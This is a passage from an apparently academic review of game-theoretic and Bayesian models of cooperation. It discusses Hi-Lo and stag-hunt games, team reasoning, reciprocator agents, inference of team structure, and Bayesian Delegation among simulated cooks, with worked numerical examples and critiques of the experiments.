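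Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, add learning to such a hierarchy. They assume that a player's level *k* follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ:

P(k) = exp(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

With λ = 1.5, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. An agent starts with a prior for λ whose mean is a/b. After seeing a partner play *m* rounds at levels k₁ to kₘ, it updates its estimate to (a + the sum of those levels) / (b + m). For example, with a = 3 and b = 2, three rounds at levels 0, 1 and 1 lower the estimate from 1.5 to 1. The update assumes the agent can tell which level produced a move, which is difficult when players at several levels would make the same move. Computing an exact best response to a mixture of levels can also be impossible, so Zhu and colleagues approximate it. They have not yet published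 any experiments with the framework.

Deep recursion is a doubtful account of everyday cooperation. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2012) found that measures of strategic intelligence generally did not correlate with people's levels of reasoning, and suggested that level-based reasoning is one of many heuristics, which people use only in some settings. In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) analysed an evolutionary model in which cooperation favoured agents with shallower recursion.

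Assistance avoids the regress by making one partner's goal count for both. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine infers the reward from what the person does and tries to increase it. This works well when one side serves the other, but two assistants can get in each other's way. If Ana would rather take the sofa through the front door and Ben prefers the side door, and each adopts the other's goal, she will pull towards the side door and he towards the front.

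### The Hi-Lo game

The *Hi-Lo game* shows most clearly what a joint goal might add. Two players, Ana and Ben, choose High or Low at the same time without communicating. Each cell in the table lists Ana's payoff first.

| | Ben chooses High | Ben chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ana chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ana expects Ben to choose High with probability *p*, High is worth 2*p* to her and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so she should choose High if *p* is above 1/3. If each expects the other to choose Low, Low is the best response for both, so this outcome is stable even though both would prefer that they both choose High.

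Nearly everyone chooses High, as Gold and Colman (2018) point out in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, yet standard game theory can't explain why. Ana and Ben each have a reason to choose High only if they expect the other to. Inferring Ben's goal doesn't help Ana because she already knows that he wants the payoff of 2. Thinking about what he thinks she thinks only repeats the problem at another level.

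Game theorists have tried other ways to avoid this circular reasoning. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, but they regarded it as a stopgap and Harsanyi later dropped it. The High pair is also a focal point because it has the highest payoff. But Gilbert objects that the fact that a combination of actions stands out doesn't give either player a reason to do her part in it.

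Caring about the partner doesn't help either. Suppose Ana gives weight λ to her own payoff and 1 − λ to Ben's, where λ now stands for her selfishness. Their payoffs are equal in every cell of the table, so the weighted average equals Ana's own payoff for any λ, and assistance leaves the game unchanged. A designer of both players could work out the best pair of policies in advance and have them both choose High, but the designer would then have solved the problem for them by treating them as a unit.

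In Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden's theories of *team reasoning*, the players treat themselves as a unit. Ana asks "What do we want, and what should I do to play my part?" rather than "What do I want, and what should I do to get it, given what he will do?" She looks for the pair of actions that is best for both of them, finds that this is High and High, and chooses High. Ben does the same. Gold and Colman stress that this requires a change in who is choosing as well as in what counts as a good outcome. The individual members still do the reasoning, as in Tuomela's we-mode.

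The Imagined We has the same structure, but its soft-max choice rule makes the outcome less certain. With β = 3 and a group utility equal to one player's payoff, the joint policy assigns a probability of 0.948 to both players choosing High. If Ana and Ben each draw a joint action independently, they both choose High 90% of the time.

Chandra and colleagues show how a model can go wrong by choosing for two people at once. In their example, Zoe is looking for Ali and has to choose a bar. A careless program selects Ali's bar together with Zoe's, so it wrongly predicts that they will almost certainly meet, even though Zoe has no control over where Ali goes. Their programming language, memo, rejects a comparable mistake in which Zoe acts as if she already knew where he was. A team reasoner has no control over her partner either, so her plan for both of them is useful only if he is likely to make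 the same plan.

Gold and Colman accordingly assume common knowledge that both players reason as a team, but Bacharach also developed a version for players who are unsure whether the other does. In Hi-Lo, Ana should choose High as long as the probability that Ben is reasoning as a team exceeds 1/3, even if he would certainly choose Low otherwise. Bacharach treats identifying with a group as a matter of how people happen to see a problem, and Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show that rationality requires it. Team reasoning therefore explains why people who identify with a group choose High, but not why they identify with it.

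### Starting from a random partner

*Testing team reasoning* (2022) notes that a cognitive hierarchy can also explain why people choose High. If a level-0 player chooses at random, High is worth ½ × 2 = 1 to a level-1 player and Low only ½ × 1 = ½. Level 1 therefore chooses High, and so does every level above it. With λ = 1.5 in the Poisson version, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the players below her choose at random and 60% choose High. She therefore expects her partner to choose High with probability 0.8, well above the 1/3 at which High becomes the better choice.

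Gold and Colman reject a similar argument, which says that Ana should give Ben's two choices equal probability because she has no evidence about him. If this were sound, Ben could predict that she would choose High, and he would then certainly choose High himself, making her assumption false. This is a good objection to the argument as an account of fully rational players who know that they are both rational, but it doesn't apply to a hierarchy, which allows players to be wrong about each other. Two level-1 players coordinate because each mistakenly believes the other is equally likely to choose either option.

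The hierarchy's predictions also depend on how level-0 players choose. If they chose High less than a third of the time, level 1 would choose Low, and so would every higher level. Assuming that level-0 players choose at random is simple, but a theory of coordination should explain why people's reasoning starts there.

Both theories predict High in Hi-Lo, but their predictions differ in Robert Aumann's version of the stag hunt. Two hunters who go for the stag get 9 each, while a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if the other also hunts a hare. With a partner who chooses at random, hunting the stag gives 4.5 on average and hunting a hare gives 7.5, so a hierarchy that starts with a random player leads to hares at every later level. Team reasoners hunt the stag, which gives each of them the highest payoff in the game.

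Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2013) compared team reasoning, a cognitive hierarchy and a third theory in two experiments, using games with no obvious best outcome for everyone. They concluded that each theory partly explained how people chose, although level-1 reasoning, helped by a habit of avoiding the worst payoff, tended to be the most common. Some people may therefore choose High in Hi-Lo because it is best for "us", and others because it is the better bet when the other player is unpredictable.

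### Inferring whether a partner is cooperating

The Imagined We assumes that there is a group. Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, instead modelled agents who can either plan jointly or best-respond, and who infer which their partner is doing. They tested the model on people playing simple video games. Two players simultaneously move coloured circles around a grid. A player loses a point for trying to move but not for waiting. A player who reaches a square of her own colour gets 10 points and the round ends, so both can get the 10 points only if they arrive on the same turn.

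In cooperative mode, an agent imagines a group agent that controls both circles and has the utility

U(group) = w × U(player 1) + (1 − w) × U(player 2)

where *w* is the weight that the group gives to player 1. The agent computes a soft-max joint policy for the group and gets her own policy from it by summing over her partner's possible moves. In competitive mode, she best-responds to a level-0 player who heads for his goal as if nobody else were there. On a grid, this is a more natural starting point than a random player, because it is easy to imagine what someone would do alone.

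After each round, the agent infers her partner's mode:

P(mode | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | mode) × P(mode)

How much an observer learns from seeing two players reach their goals together depends on the game. In a coordination game, self-interested players might also do this, so it is weak evidence of cooperation. In a social dilemma, where each player is tempted to compete but both do worse if both compete, only the cooperative mode predicts that they will reach their goals together.

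The weight *w* helps break ties in joint planning. In one of the games, one player has to walk around the other and gets 7 points, while the other gets 9. With equal weights, the group utility is the same whoever takes the long route. If *w* is 0.6 in Ana's favour, the group utility is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2 when Ben walks around and 7.8 when Ana does, so Ben should do it. If each player thinks their own points count for more, both will wait for the other to move. The agents therefore also infer *w* from earlier rounds, and their weights converge over time. But a player who holds out for the short route can make it the norm for her partner to take the long one, so a shared plan may still be unfair. When several plans are equally good for both players, such as both going clockwise or both going anticlockwise, the agents favour whatever worked before.

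About 50 pairs of people played each of four games for 30 rounds, earning bonuses for their points. For each pair, the model used the earlier rounds to predict whether both players would reach a goal in the next one. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual rates of joint success across pairs. The full model was compared with one that always planned jointly and one that always competed.

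| Game | Full model | Better of the one-mode models | Worse of the one-mode models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game 1 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Coordination game 2 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Social dilemma 1 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Social dilemma 2 | 0.97 | −0.03 | −0.09 |

The full model's 0.97 is less remarkable because the model was given each pair's behavior up to that point. A rule that predicted a repeat of the last round might also have done well, but the researchers don't report one. The full model's lead over the one-mode models is more informative, especially in the dilemmas, where neither came close to matching its result. People seem to switch between cooperating and competing depending on what their partner does.

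The results provide less evidence about whether cooperating players imagine a group agent, because Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not test a player who chooses individually but cares about her partner's points. Such a player could also cooperate with those who cooperate and compete with those who don't.

### Cooperation without a "we"

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, later built an agent of roughly this kind, the *Bayesian Reciprocator*. It values another player's payoff to the extent that it believes the other player values payoffs in the same way. With two players, Ben's utility is

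U(Ben) = Ben's payoff + B × Ana's payoff

where *B* is the probability he gives to her being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. Ben has no group goal and plans only his own action.

Suppose Ben can give up 1 so that Ana gets 3. He does this if 3*B* is more than 1, that is, if *B* is above 1/3. Reciprocators start with *B* = 0.5, so they start out generous. If the only other types are selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and altruists, who value everyone's payoffs equally, each starts with a probability of 0.25.

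Now suppose players do the opposite of what they intend one time in 40. If Ana moves first and keeps her money, Ben's probability that she is a Reciprocator drops from 0.5 to 0.048, because a Reciprocator would have kept it only by mistake. But if Ben had kept his money first, a Reciprocator would have thought he was selfish and kept hers too. If Ana then keeps her money, his probability that she is a Reciprocator rises to 0.661. What Ben should infer from her choice therefore depends on what she had reason to believe about him.

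To draw this distinction, Ben needs a model of Ana's model of him. The Reciprocator avoids an endless hierarchy of such models by computing what someone who had seen everything that both players saw would believe, and using this as each player's view of the other. The Imagined We similarly uses only public information, though the Reciprocator has no joint goal. Both are vulnerable to misperceived actions, which leave the players with different beliefs while each assumes that they agree.

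Evolutionary simulations tested the agent in populations where players tended to copy the types that earned most. Each interaction offered new costs, benefits and options, so players could not directly apply a fixed rule such as "do what your partner did last time". In a population of ten, selfish players did best when each pair met fewer than three times, but with three or more meetings, Reciprocators were the most common type. With nine meetings, Reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of actions were errors. When players met only once but could watch each other's dealings with third parties, cooperation survived even when more than 20% of actions were errors, but collapsed once players misperceived about 7.5% of actions. Reciprocators also beat tit-for-tat and other well-known strategies in most versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

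These results show that cooperation can evolve without a "we", at least in the simulated games. They don't show that people cooperate this way, because the study had no human participants. Most of its games also avoid the problem that team reasoning was designed to solve, since only one player at a time decides whether to help. In Hi-Lo, Ana and Ben always get the same payoff, so the Reciprocator's formula just multiplies every payoff by 1 + B. Even if both players are certain that the other is a Reciprocator, each should choose High only if the other's probability of choosing High is above 1/3.

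### Memory for a partner's goals

If people represent a task as something "we" are doing, they might remember their partner's targets in addition to their own. *What's Yours Is Mine* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments, each with 15 pairs of strangers. Partners sat side by side and searched the same display of pictures for different kinds of target, such as animals for one and plants for the other. Each pressed a key to report whether their own kind of target was there, and a trial counted as a success only if both were right. Afterwards, they took an unexpected test of which pictures they had seen.

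In the first experiment, participants recognised 79% of the old pictures from their own category, 54% from their partner's and 29% of the distractors, which belonged to neither. They also claimed to recognise some new pictures, at rates that differed between categories. The table corrects for this by subtracting the proportion of new pictures they claimed to recognise from the proportion of old ones they recognised.

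| Test | Own category | Partner's category | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Experiment 3, same day | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Experiment 3, three days later | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Participants clearly remembered more of their partner's targets than of the distractors on the first day. The evidence that this difference lasts for three days is weaker. The correction removes a little over 40% of the gap, and even without it the reported Bayes factor is only about 1.5, which barely favours a difference. The recognition test on the first day may also have refreshed participants' memory of the pictures.

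The search times are mixed too. A partner's target slowed participants by 172 milliseconds in the second experiment, but the smaller delays in the first experiment and on the first day of the third were not statistically significant. When partners in the third experiment swapped categories three days later, a partner's target again caused a significant delay, but participants had searched for that same category on the first day, so an old habit could explain it. Participants were also faster overall after the swap, but practice may explain this, since no group returned to search for its original category as a comparison.

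Li and colleagues interpret the memory advantage as support for a "we" representation, because both partners had to succeed. But every pair in their experiments had this shared goal, so the design can't show that the goal caused the advantage. Someone who keeps track of what individuals want would also notice and remember a partner's targets. Earlier experiments by Xun He and colleagues, which Li and colleagues describe, give this explanation some support, because partners performed their tasks separately and still remembered more pictures from the other's category than from a baseline category.

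A better test would keep the displays and the seating the same and vary only whether people earn their reward jointly, separately or in competition. If the advantage depends on a joint goal, it should be largest when the pair earn jointly. If it comes from tracking individuals, it should remain when they earn separately, and perhaps also when they compete, since knowing a rival's goal is useful.

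### Where the approaches agree and differ

All four approaches predict much the same behaviour when there is only one animal worth hunting and it takes two to catch it. Their predictions also converge once a hunt is well under way. Suppose Ana and Ben have taken several steps towards prey 1. If Ana best-responds, she expects Ben to carry on and joins him. If she assists him, she has already inferred that he wants prey 1. If she has a joint goal, she draws prey 1 as that goal almost every time. A successful chase is therefore poor evidence for any one approach over the others.

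Simple games distinguish the two approaches better. The table adds the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. In the assistance case, Ana adopts Ben's payoffs as her own and Ben keeps his. The last row describes two Bayesian Reciprocators who are certain of each other. Each fraction in the table is how probable the partner's matching choice has to be.

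| Approach | Hi-Lo | Aumann's stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | High if above 1/3 | Stag if above 7/8 | Both defect |
| Hierarchy with a random start | High | Hare | Both defect |
| Ana assists Ben | High if above 1/3 | Both hunt the stag | Ana cooperates, Ben defects |
| Joint goal | High | Stag | Both cooperate |
| Reciprocators | High if above 1/3 | Stag if above 3/8 | Both cooperate |

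Assistance does surprisingly well in the stag hunt. Whatever Ben does, he is better off if Ana hunts the stag, so she will hunt it, and he then prefers to join her. In the prisoner's dilemma, assisting Ben leaves her with nothing, though this wouldn't matter for a machine with no interests of its own.

Reciprocators come closest to having a joint goal, and artificial agents that share a reward face the same incentives. They can reach the same outcome as team reasoners in all three games, but in two of them they first need a reason to expect each other to make the right choice. A short history of playing together could easily provide one, so the first round with a stranger is better evidence of whether players are reciprocators or team reasoners than the thirtieth round with the same partner.

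Team reasoning and the Imagined We can also favour different choices. Suppose Ana and Ben can meet at any of three places, two of which pay 10 each and the third 9, and nothing distinguishes the two tens. If both go for a ten, they will pick the same one only half the time, for an average of 5, so team reasoners choose the 9. The imagined controller would favour the tens because it could send both players to the same one. But Ana and Ben would draw their parts separately, so with β = 1 they would meet only 38% of the time. If they could see each other and change course, the difference would matter much less, because after one chance match they would know where to go. A hierarchy with a random start also favours the tens, since with a random partner each ten is worth 3.33 on average and the 9 is worth 3.

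Modelling the partner as an individual has the advantage when something about him changes, as when Ben hurts his ankle.

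## Inferring who is on a team and who does what

Now that Ben has hurt his ankle, Ana might do better to hunt with somebody else or to give him a job that needs no running. The Imagined We allows for neither, because it assumes one fixed group with one undivided task. Dropping that assumption adds two unknowns. The first is the *team structure*, which is the grouping of agents into teams, where an agent acting alone counts as a team of one. Someone watching three hunters needs it to know who is hunting with whom. The second is the *sub-task allocation*, which assigns a team's members to the parts of their joint goal. A person who joins Ben in a kitchen must work it out before choosing a job.

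### Counting the possibilities

Ana and Ben are making a salad, and three sub-tasks are open: chopping the tomato, chopping the lettuce and fetching a plate. If each of them takes one, there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible allocations. They work on the same sub-task in three of these and on different ones in the other six. In general, *n* agents and *s* open sub-tasks give sⁿ allocations.

Two agents have two possible team structures, together or apart. Three agents have five, because they can all be together, all be apart, or split in three ways into a pair and a single agent.

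| Agents | Team structures | Allocations, 3 sub-tasks | Allocations, 5 sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 25 |
| 3 | 5 | 27 | 125 |
| 4 | 15 | 81 | 625 |
| 5 | 52 | 243 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 115,975 | 59,049 | 9,765,625 |

The number of hypotheses grows further if each team also has its own goal. With three hunters and four prey, a single team of three has 4 possible goals. There are three ways to split the hunters into a pair and a loner, and each allows 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of goals. Three loners allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The total is 4 + 3 × 16 + 64 = 116 hypotheses, compared with the 4 that a hunter in the Imagined We considers.

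### Building teams out of simpler plans

An observer who wants to compare team structures has to know how the agents would behave under each one. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, generate this behaviour with three operations:

- *Joint planning* treats several players as one agent that maximises the sum of their rewards. Each player then does her part of the plan.
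- *Best response* finds the plan that earns a single player the most when nobody else has any decisions left to make.
- *Replacement* takes players whose policies are already settled and turns them into part of the environment, so that the remaining players face a smaller game.

The operations start from naive policies, such as moving at random or ignoring everyone else. The output of one operation can be the input of another, so they can build quite elaborate relationships, which Shum and colleagues call *Composable Team Hierarchies*. Suppose Ben and a third hunter, Cara, team up to beat Ana to the prey. The model first fixes Ana's behavior to a naive policy, which leaves a two-player game that Ben and Cara plan jointly. It then fixes Ben and Cara's behavior to that joint plan and finds Ana's best response. Without joint planning, the operations produce a cognitive hierarchy.

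Bayes' rule then selects among the structures:

P(structure | actions, states) ∝ P(structure) × P(action 1 | state 1, structure) × P(action 2 | state 2, structure) × …

Soft-max choice gives the probability of each action. Shum and colleagues apply the rule to one agent's actions at a time, but a simplified example can treat all three hunters together. Ana, Ben and Cara each stand between the stag and their own hare. Each hunter steps towards the stag with probability 0.8 if they have a teammate, and towards their hare with probability 0.8 if they don't. All five structures start out equally probable. Ana and Ben then step towards the stag, while Cara steps towards her hare.

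| Team structure | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0.128 | 0.174 |
| Ana and Ben together, Cara alone | 0.512 | 0.696 |
| Ana and Cara together, Ben alone | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Ben and Cara together, Ana alone | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| All alone | 0.032 | 0.043 |

The observer finds the probability that Ana and Ben are on the same team by adding the probabilities of all the structures that put them together, which gives 0.870. For Ana and Cara, the sum is 0.217. An observer who kept only the most probable structure would assign probabilities of 1 and 0, although one step is hardly enough evidence for such certainty.

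### How people judge three hunters

Shum and colleagues tested the model on 37 people in the United States, using nine scenes of a stag hunt on a grid. Each scene had three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare stayed still and was worth one point to the hunter who caught it. A stag ran from nearby hunters, and at least two of them had to enter its square at the same moment to catch it. It was worth 20 points, which the hunters split. The hunt ended with the first catch.

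In the first experiment, participants watched each scene and rated at three points how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. Nine scenes, three points and three pairs gave 81 average ratings. The model's inferences correlated with these ratings at 0.90, with a typical error of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model kept only the best-fitting team structure, the correlation fell slightly, to 0.86, but the error rose to 0.28. People's ratings therefore seem to reflect their uncertainty about the teams as well as their best guess.

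A single move was often enough to reveal a team, but it could also reverse that inference. In one scene, hunter A seemed to be following B to a stag but then turned back for a hare, and both the participants' and the model's judgments changed. The model's judgments were generally more confident than people's, but in one scene people were quicker to see two hunters as a team. When the researchers gave cooperation a higher prior probability, the model came closer to people's ratings of that scene.

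In the second experiment, participants predicted each hunter's next move. The model's predictions correlated with theirs at 0.74, and its best-fitting structure did almost as well at 0.73. A cognitive hierarchy model without joint planning reached only 0.38, so people apparently expected hunters to do more than best-respond.

The results don't establish that people reason through joint plans, because a simpler rule might also explain the ratings. Hunters who cooperate on a stag have to converge on it, so a participant could have rated a pair as a team whenever both moved towards the same stag. Shum and colleagues don't report testing such a rule, but they propose scenes with doors that open at the press of a button, or hunters who can block each other's way, in which teammates would often move apart. The test is worth running because a last-move heuristic nearly matched the best model in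 Baker and colleagues' mazes.

### Searching millions of teams and goals

Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their computations scale poorly with the number of agents. The difficulty was already familiar to researchers who wrote programs to recognise team plans. The 2017 survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* describes a method from 2002 that inferred a team's current plan from messages its members sent each other. It also cites a 2010 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that even a restricted version of the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently as the problem grows.

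*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a method that avoids examining most of the possible combinations of teams and goals. In the paper's test, four agents work in two pairs, and each pair stacks blocks in an order that the observer has to infer. There are six ways to assign the agents to the two pairs and 1,092 possible goals for each pair, which gives 6 × 1,092 × 1,092 = 7,154,784 hypotheses.

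Their program scores each possible pair with each possible goal by the log-likelihood of the pair's actions, then adds the scores of two pairs to score a complete hypothesis. If the best goals for two pairs score −5 and −7, no hypothesis with those pairs can score above −12. If the program already has ten hypotheses that score better, it can skip this pairing. By the last step it had to construct only 10 complete hypotheses, and it returned the same ranking as a search through all possible hypotheses. The whole search ran only 2.4 to 2.9 times faster, because the program still had to score many pairs with many goals.

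The program always had the right teams and goals by the end. On average it identified the teams after 1.6 steps and the goals after 6.4, in runs that lasted about 7 steps. An observer who wanted to help would have learned the goal almost too late. The early success with teams is less impressive because each pair had its own set of blocks, so the block an agent touched was a strong clue to its team. Thomas and colleagues tested only five runs at each level of noise and describe the benchmark as a proof of concept.

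The shortcut works only if a team's score doesn't depend on what the other teams want. It therefore doesn't work for cases like Ben and Cara's alliance against Ana, where their moves make sense only in light of Ana's.

### Dividing the work within a team

Two cooks who know they are a team may still both reach for the same tomato. In *Too Many Cooks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) take the team as given and infer who does which task. Their algorithm, *Bayesian Delegation*, runs separately in each of several simulated cooks, who share a reward but cannot communicate. The kitchens are grids inspired by the video game *Overcooked*. A cook can carry one item at a time and passes it to another by leaving it on a counter.

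Each cook first lists the possible allocations of all the cooks, including herself, to the sub-tasks they can start now. Nobody can plate the lettuce until it has been chopped, so Ana and Ben can each start only by chopping the tomato or the lettuce. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 allocations.

The prior favours allocations whose sub-tasks take little time:

P(allocation) ∝ the sum of 1 / cost over the sub-tasks in the allocation

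Each sub-task in an allocation adds 1/n to the allocation's weight, where n is roughly the number of time steps the sub-task needs. Suppose Ana needs 4 steps to chop the tomato and 8 to chop the lettuce, while Ben needs 8 and 4. If each takes the nearer vegetable, the weight is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If they swap, it is 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25. If they work together on either vegetable and need 4 steps, it is 1/4 = 0.25, because that allocation has only one sub-task. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.25 gives a prior probability of 0.4 for the first allocation and 0.2 for each of the other three.

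The likelihood measures how well the cooks' latest moves fit each allocation:

P(joint action | state, allocation) ∝ the product, over the cooks, of exp(β × Q)

Q is the value of a cook's move for her allocated sub-task. When two cooks share a sub-task, the values come from a fictitious planner that controls both cooks, as in the Imagined We. The planner can find, for example, that the quickest way to chop a tomato is for one cook to put it on the counter and the other to take it to the knife.

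To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each cook steps towards the vegetable in her allocation with probability 0.8 and towards the other vegetable with probability 0.2, whether or not the other cook has the same allocation. The table shows what happens after both cooks take one step towards the tomato, and after both take a second.

| Allocation | Prior | Likelihood of each joint step | After one step | After two |
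|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana tomato, Ben lettuce | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.276 | 0.105 |
| Ana lettuce, Ben tomato | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.138 | 0.052 |
| Both tomato | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.552 | 0.839 |
| Both lettuce | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.034 | 0.003 |

Each cook acts on the most probable task allocation, whereas a hunter in the Imagined We draws a goal at random. At the start, Ana expects Ben to handle the lettuce. After one joint step, she expects him to work on the tomato with her, so she plans both their actions and carries out her own.

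If the most probable allocation gives the cooks different sub-tasks, Ana uses best response instead. She predicts Ben's path by assuming he does his sub-task as if everyone else stood still, then plans her own route around him. Bayesian Delegation therefore combines two of the approaches to cooperation that the Hi-Lo game separates. Cooks who share a sub-task plan as a "we", while cooks with different sub-tasks plan as individuals who want the same meal.

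The update uses only the history that all the cooks have seen, so it leaves out Ana's private knowledge of which sub-task she chose. The cooks can still reach different probabilities, because each runs a separate planner that explores at random. Whenever a cook finishes a sub-task or a new sub-task becomes available, all the cooks calculate a new prior from the state of the kitchen. This makes sense because the old allocation no longer applies, but it also discards anything they have learned about each other, such as that Ben tends to leave the chopping to Ana.

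### What the simulated cooks achieved

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm in three kitchens. In one, the cooks could move freely between the two sides. In another, they had to pass through a narrow gap, and in the third, a counter kept each cook on one side. The recipes were a plate of chopped tomato, separate plates of tomato and lettuce, and a salad with both on one plate. The researchers ran every combination of kitchen and recipe 20 times and stopped each run after 100 steps.

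They compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler versions. One started with equal probabilities for all allocations, and one never updated its prior. A "divide and conquer" version ruled out shared sub-tasks, and a greedy version took whichever sub-task it could finish soonest, regardless of what the others were doing. Completion is the average share of sub-tasks the team finished.

| Version | Steps, two cooks | Completion, two cooks | Steps, three cooks | Completion, three cooks |
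|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.29 | 0.98 | 34.52 | 0.96 |
| Equal prior | 50.42 | 0.94 | 56.84 | 0.91 |
| No updating | 37.58 | 0.95 | 41.34 | 0.92 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.57 | 0.61 | 67.21 | 0.67 |
| Greedy | 71.11 | 0.57 | 75.87 | 0.62 |

With two cooks, most of Bayesian Delegation's advantage over the simpler versions comes from a good prior sense of which jobs are quick and the ability to share them, rather than from inferring what the other cook is doing. Removing the updates adds only about 2 steps, while removing the informed prior adds about 15. Updating matters more with three cooks, where it saves about 7 steps, although adding a third cook to a pair that uses Bayesian Delegation saves less than one step.

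Updating beliefs is also essential in a few cases that the averages don't show. When a counter divides the kitchen, neither cook can make the salad alone, and they have to settle on whether to plate the tomato first, plate the lettuce first, or combine the two before plating them. Cooks that never updated their beliefs often got stuck, with one holding the plate and the other the lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down. Cooks with Bayesian Delegation could give way as long as the team made progress. The divide-and-conquer and greedy versions failed in this kitchen because they could not represent passing an item across the counter as a shared job.

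Wu and colleagues also compared the algorithm's inferences with people's. Sixty people watched six scenes of two cooks and rated how likely each allocation was, making 51 judgements each. The analysis included only the 45 whose practice answers showed that they understood the task (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Too many cooks*, an earlier version of the paper). Bayesian Delegation matched the average judgements better than any of the four simpler versions. In one scene, a cook who puts a chopped tomato on the counter might be passing it on for plating or freeing her hands to chop lettuce. Both people and the model favoured plating after a few more moves.

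This is reasonable evidence that observers consider both how long jobs take and what the cooks do. However, the researchers fitted β (1.3) to these same judgements, so they did not test the model's predictions on new data. The participants also only watched, and someone who is cooking may track her partner differently.

### Finished parts, new orders and overlapping recipes

Wu and colleagues point out that a cook who shares a sub-task cannot tell when her own part is over. Suppose Ana's job is to pass the lettuce across the counter so that Ben can chop it. Once she has put it down, her part is done and she could prepare for the next sub-task. But the algorithm treats the shared sub-task as unfinished until the lettuce is chopped. It also considers only sub-tasks that somebody can start now, so she has no reason to prepare for a later one. A possible remedy comes from Grosz and Kraus's SharedPlans,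 in which some member or subgroup takes on each step of a full plan. Splitting "chop the lettuce" into passing and chopping would show where Ana's part ends, but it would add sub-tasks and therefore allocations.

*Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026) also extends Bayesian Delegation, to settings where new orders arrive while the cooks are working and a cook may be unable to see part of the kitchen. Each cook therefore keeps probabilities for what is out of sight, such as whether the other cook has already made something. When their probabilities over the possible task allocations are too close to even, the cooks tell each other who they think is doing what.

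When the cooks could see everything, the extended version did about as well as the original method, which the researchers had adapted to handle new orders. When they couldn't, the same agent without communication took nearly 60% longer, an average of 18 more steps. The tests were small, with two layouts and six runs of each configuration, and they assumed that sending messages carried no penalty and that messages always arrived. Groholski and colleagues also kept the set of cooks fixed, and their messages are only about the allocation, so Ana still can't tell Ben that her part is done and ask what he needs next.

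Another weakness appears when several goals begin the same way. Pancakes and muffins both start with mixing batter, so an observer who sees someone mixing batter learns little about which she is making. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that Bayesian Delegation gives these shared steps too much weight and that its inferences stay uncertain for too long. With an accurate likelihood, a step that is equally probable under both goals should leave their odds unchanged, so the overlap alone would slow the inference but not make it wrong.

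Their robot tries to shorten the wait by steering the person towards a *critical decision point*, a state in which different goals call for different next actions. It finds these points by adding up how much the predicted actions differ between each pair of goals. Seeing the person stir doesn't help to distinguish two goals if both make stirring 80% probable, but if one makes reaching for a frying pan 80% probable and the other 20%, seeing her reach for it multiplies the odds in favour of the first goal by four. The robot weighs this information against progress on the meal. Ghose and colleagues report that it inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with, including Bayesian Delegation. However, their robot infers which meal a person has in mind and assumes that she won't change it, whereas Bayesian Delegation starts from a known recipe and infers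 who is doing which part.

Larger groups remain difficult for all these methods. Wu and colleagues expect such groups to need hierarchies, norms and conventions, which are less flexible but greatly reduce how much each member has to infer. If ten cooks each choose among five sub-tasks, there are nearly ten million possible allocations. If a head cook first assigns two cooks to each sub-task, there is no allocation left to infer. Shum and colleagues suggest that people narrow down the possible teams by visible signs of membership, such as dress or language, and note that this could produce biases. For example, an observer who relies on dress may mistake two strangers in the same coat for a team.

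## Movements, signals and instructions as evidence of a joint goal

A head cook who calls out the jobs saves the others from having to infer them, but most groups manage with far less explicit instruction. In an example from Stacy and colleagues, two people are sitting at a table when one exclaims "the glass!" and the other moves her glass back from the edge. The speaker doesn't mention the edge or say what to do. If a pair of eyeglasses is also on the table, even the object is ambiguous. The listener infers the rest from what both of them can see and would want.

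### When a signal is worth sending

In the Imagined We, a signal is one more action, which the speaker chooses by soft-max for the good of the group. But a word can't catch a deer or move a glass, so the model needs some way to give it a utility. Stacy and colleagues do this by following its effects. The signal changes what the members think "we" want, which changes what they do, and what they do has ordinary costs and rewards:

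P(signal | goal) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the signal)

expected utility of the signal = the sum, over actions, of P(action | signal) × utility of the action for the goal

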